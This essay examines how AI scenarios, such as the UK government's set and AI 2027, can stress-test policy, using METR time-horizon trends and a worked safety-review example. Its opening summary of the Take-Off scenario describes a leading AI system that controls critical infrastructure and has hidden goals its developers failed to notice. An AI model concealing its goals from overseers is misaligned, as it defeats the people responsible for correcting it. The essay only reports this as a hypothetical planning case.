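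In the fastest scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 because AI systems have taken over the research that improves them. The economy grows quickly while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system controls critical infrastructure and has hidden goals that its developers failed to notice.

The Government Office for Science says that the scenarios are "not predictions" and that estimating their likelihood is outside the scope of its work. It also leaves out any response by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes. Officials are meant to ask where a policy fails in each scenario, who gains and loses, and which actions help in more than one scenario.

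Despite the disclaimer, some of the text reads like a forecast. The key findings state that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced development. These predictions may well be right, but an official who treats them as background facts won't test a plan against a future in which they are false.

Take-Off also combines the highest scores for capability and job losses with the lowest for security and international cooperation. If a policy fails in Take-Off, an official still has to find out which of these caused the failure, for example by keeping the capability score at 5 and raising the security score. The scenarios also don't define what counts as passing. A bank passes a stress test if it stays above its minimum capital, but two officials could read the same scenario and disagree about whether a policy had failed.

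Think tanks have written similar scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios with two endings each, built mainly on whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer or many lead the field. They range from a plateau, in which developers run out of good data, to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. The paper presents them as material for stress-testing policy, but it also makes a judgement about probability by calling scenarios without disruption unlikely.

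The similarities between these sets of scenarios aren't independent evidence that the futures they describe are likely. The Centre for Future Generations took informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and the Government Office for Science thanks Hobbs, among other outside experts, for contributing.

### AI 2027 as a forecast

*AI 2027* resembles these documents but is meant as a forecast. In it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its research until they surpass people at everything. They called the story their best guess and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also invited others to publish competing predictions, so that readers could judge years later who had been right.

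Up to the end of 2026, the story rests largely on extending straight lines for compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, it depends mainly on AI's effect on AI research, and the authors considered their guesses much less reliable. They thought the changes described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

The story in *AI 2027* contains many numbers that people can check. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. By January 2027, the older of its two latest models could double the pace of improvement, and the newer one triples it. As described earlier, Cotra estimated that Anthropic's algorithms in October 2026 were improving two to three times as fast as before. The comparison is rough, because Cotra measured against an earlier period in which AI already gave some help, but on this point *AI 2027* has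 held up well so far.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a confident date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were later. The most likely year can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but AGI has an 80% chance of not arriving that year, and the median is 2030. In a comment under a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his own median and recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. He was answering a reader, who replied that plenty of other people had also thought the group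 was confident about 2027.

The AI Futures Project later used scenarios for a different purpose, which was to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better. If nobody can write one, something is wrong with the policy. The group found such a problem in its own work when it wanted the US and China to agree to pause development. It realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and this became one of its priorities for the present.

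That story became the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. *AI 2040* also makes a conditional projection that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without action by the two governments. Accepting or rejecting that date doesn't settle whether the plan is worth following or could work.

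### Testing a yearly safety review

A regulator could use METR's curve to test its rules without forecasting anything. Suppose it tests the best AI agents once a year and writes rules for what they may do without supervision. To allow for progress, it designs the rules for tasks up to four times as long as the best agent can complete when tested. If that agent's horizon is 27 hours, the rules cover tasks of up to 108 hours. The regulator then checks the rules against three growth paths: METR's current doubling time, the slower one METR found for 2019 to early 2025, and no growth.

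| Path | Horizon after one year | When the horizon passes 108 hours | Time without adequate rules before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 270 hours | after 7.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Doubling every seven months | 89 hours | after 14 months | none |
| Plateau | 27 hours | never | none |

The yearly review works on two of the paths but fails on the fastest, and the planner has learned this without estimating how likely the fastest path is.

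Regulators also need time to write rules. If that takes three months, the rules based on today's test stay in force until month 15. They are now inadequate for almost eight months on the fastest path, and they also fail for the last month on the seven-month path. A planner who looked only at the yearly schedule could easily miss this delay, which matters as much as the growth rate.

Testing every six months would help but wouldn't be enough. If writing the rules takes three months, each set would have to last until nine months after its test, but on the fastest path a fourfold margin lasts only 7.2 months. It would be better to run a new test whenever the best measured horizon has doubled since the last one. On the fastest path, the horizon would then grow by another factor of 1.8 while officials wrote the new rules, reaching about 3.6 times its level at the previous test, just inside the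 fourfold margin. The regulator would run about three tests a year on the fastest path, fewer than two on the seven-month path and none on the plateau.

METR's estimates for recent models are so imprecise that the regulator could miss a real doubling under this solution. It would need a wider margin or better measurements. The example also assumes that the old rules become inadequate because AI can complete longer tasks, which may be wrong if the main risk comes from something else, such as large numbers of agents working together.

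For other plans, the plateau is the severe case. Suppose a ministry stops recruiting programmers because it expects AI to handle month-long projects, about 167 hours of work, by next year. The plan works on the fastest path, but the horizon reaches only 89 hours on the seven-month path and stays at 27 hours on the plateau. The ministry would miss this problem if it tested the plan only against rapid progress.

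The UK's health department took that risk when it adapted the government's scenarios. According to the Government Office for Science, the department treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and used only the three scenarios that include it. The department reasoned that health care depends on how the system uses advanced AI rather than on whether such AI will exist. This is a sensible way to look for problems caused by rapid change, but the department can't use it to find out which hospital plans would fail if AI progress slowed.

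### When people expect the severe case

In climate research, a high-end scenario came to be widely treated as a forecast. RCP8.5 is a pathway in which greenhouse gases reach very high levels by 2100. It was originally a high-end case, but many later studies and news reports described it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more about climate change. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that the pathway generally requires about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, more than some estimates of the coal that people could ever extract. They accepted its use for studying extreme risks, but argued that treating it as the expected outcome makes the problem look harder to solve than it is.

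The same thing could easily happen with AI, because the fastest scenario is usually the most memorable. The AI Futures Project warns that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and that a detailed story makes its events very easy to imagine. But each detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story contains ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The group thinks perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is relying on it too much, and recommends policies that would also work in many other futures.

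Calling a prediction a "scenario" can also protect it from criticism. An author can publish a dramatic story about next year, take credit if it comes true, and otherwise say it was only a scenario. *AI 2027* is much less open to this criticism than most scenarios, because its authors said they were trying to be accurate. Still, they acknowledge that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are confident about. Narratives don't give a probability for each event, such as a government nationalising AI. A short list of dated probabilities next to the story would solve most of this problem.

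### When the severe case is too mild

The OECD's paths have been too low, the opposite of the problem with RCP8.5. The fastest path, which was meant to represent acceleration, put the horizon for software tasks at about 4 hours in February 2026, when the paper came out, and about 12 hours in November. METR's estimates were about 12 hours in February and 27 in November.

Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. With that higher starting point, the fastest path gives about 6 hours for February and 19 for November. The February estimate was uncertain enough for its range to include 6 hours, but the November result was above 19 hours even on harder tasks. The path meant to represent a stall fared worst, since its ceiling was about 4.6 hours and METR had already published a longer estimate, for Claude Opus 4.5, before the paper appeared.

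The fastest path was too mild because it started from the seven-month doubling time of earlier years and sped up gradually. Its doubling time doesn't fall to 3.6 months until mid-2028. For November 2027 it gives about 60 hours, or 95 with the higher starting point, compared with 270 on METR's current trend. This makes it a poor test for a plan that has to work next year, but it later becomes extremely fast, so it is still a severe test for a plan that has to work in 2030.

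Officials who rely on the UK document could make a similar mistake. The Government Office for Science cites a doubling time of about seven months in its evidence on capability. Elsewhere it reports that horizons rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months.

Planners can avoid guessing how severe a scenario should be by calculating how fast growth would have to be for a policy to fail, then comparing that rate with the evidence. In the safety-review example, the rules have to last 15 months and the margin allows two doublings, so the policy fails if horizons double faster than every 7.5 months. METR's long-run doubling time was seven months, so the policy would have failed even on the slower historical trend, and planners don't need to settle how much faster growth might get.

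### Whether precautions need probabilities

A stress test can show that a plan fails, but not how much to spend on fixing it. Money a government spends preparing for an unlikely disaster isn't available for a likely one. Bank supervisors make the same trade-off. They test banks against 10% unemployment rather than 50%, presumably because nobody thinks it worthwhile to make banks hold enough capital to survive 50%.

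Suppose that inadequate rules would cause £200 million of damage on the fastest path, and that either of two measures would prevent it. Adding a clause that requires a new test whenever the horizon doubles costs £2 million, and a permanent testing team costs £20 million. The clause is worth buying when the chance of the fastest path is above 1%. If the clause isn't available, the team is worth buying when that chance is above 10%.

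People with very different views can agree on the clause. Someone who expects exponential growth to continue will want it, and so will someone who expects a plateau but gives the fastest path a 5% chance. Someone who thinks the data can't settle the question may still be sure the chance is more than 1%. If the team were the only option, they would disagree about it, because the person who expects a plateau would consider it a waste of money.

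Choosing between precautions takes more information. Suppose the regulator can spend the £20 million on either the testing team or keeping experienced staff in case AI progress stops, but can't afford both. Keeping the staff would save £100 million on the plateau. The team is then the better choice if the fastest path is more than half as likely as the plateau. The regulator needs a rough idea of how likely one path is relative to the other, but not exact probabilities.

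Supporters of scenarios reply that such numbers can give a false sense of precision. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, so planners should compare strategies across several futures. But the essay presents this as an addition to forecasting, and the two work well together. A stress test identifies which failures matter and how likely they must be before each precaution is worth taking. Forecasters then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

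*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, likewise calls for governments to combine scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections". For the safety review, the most useful projection would be the probability that horizons keep doubling faster than every 7.5 months over the next 15 months. Forecasters could update it each time METR publishes new results, and anyone could check afterwards how accurate the forecasts were.
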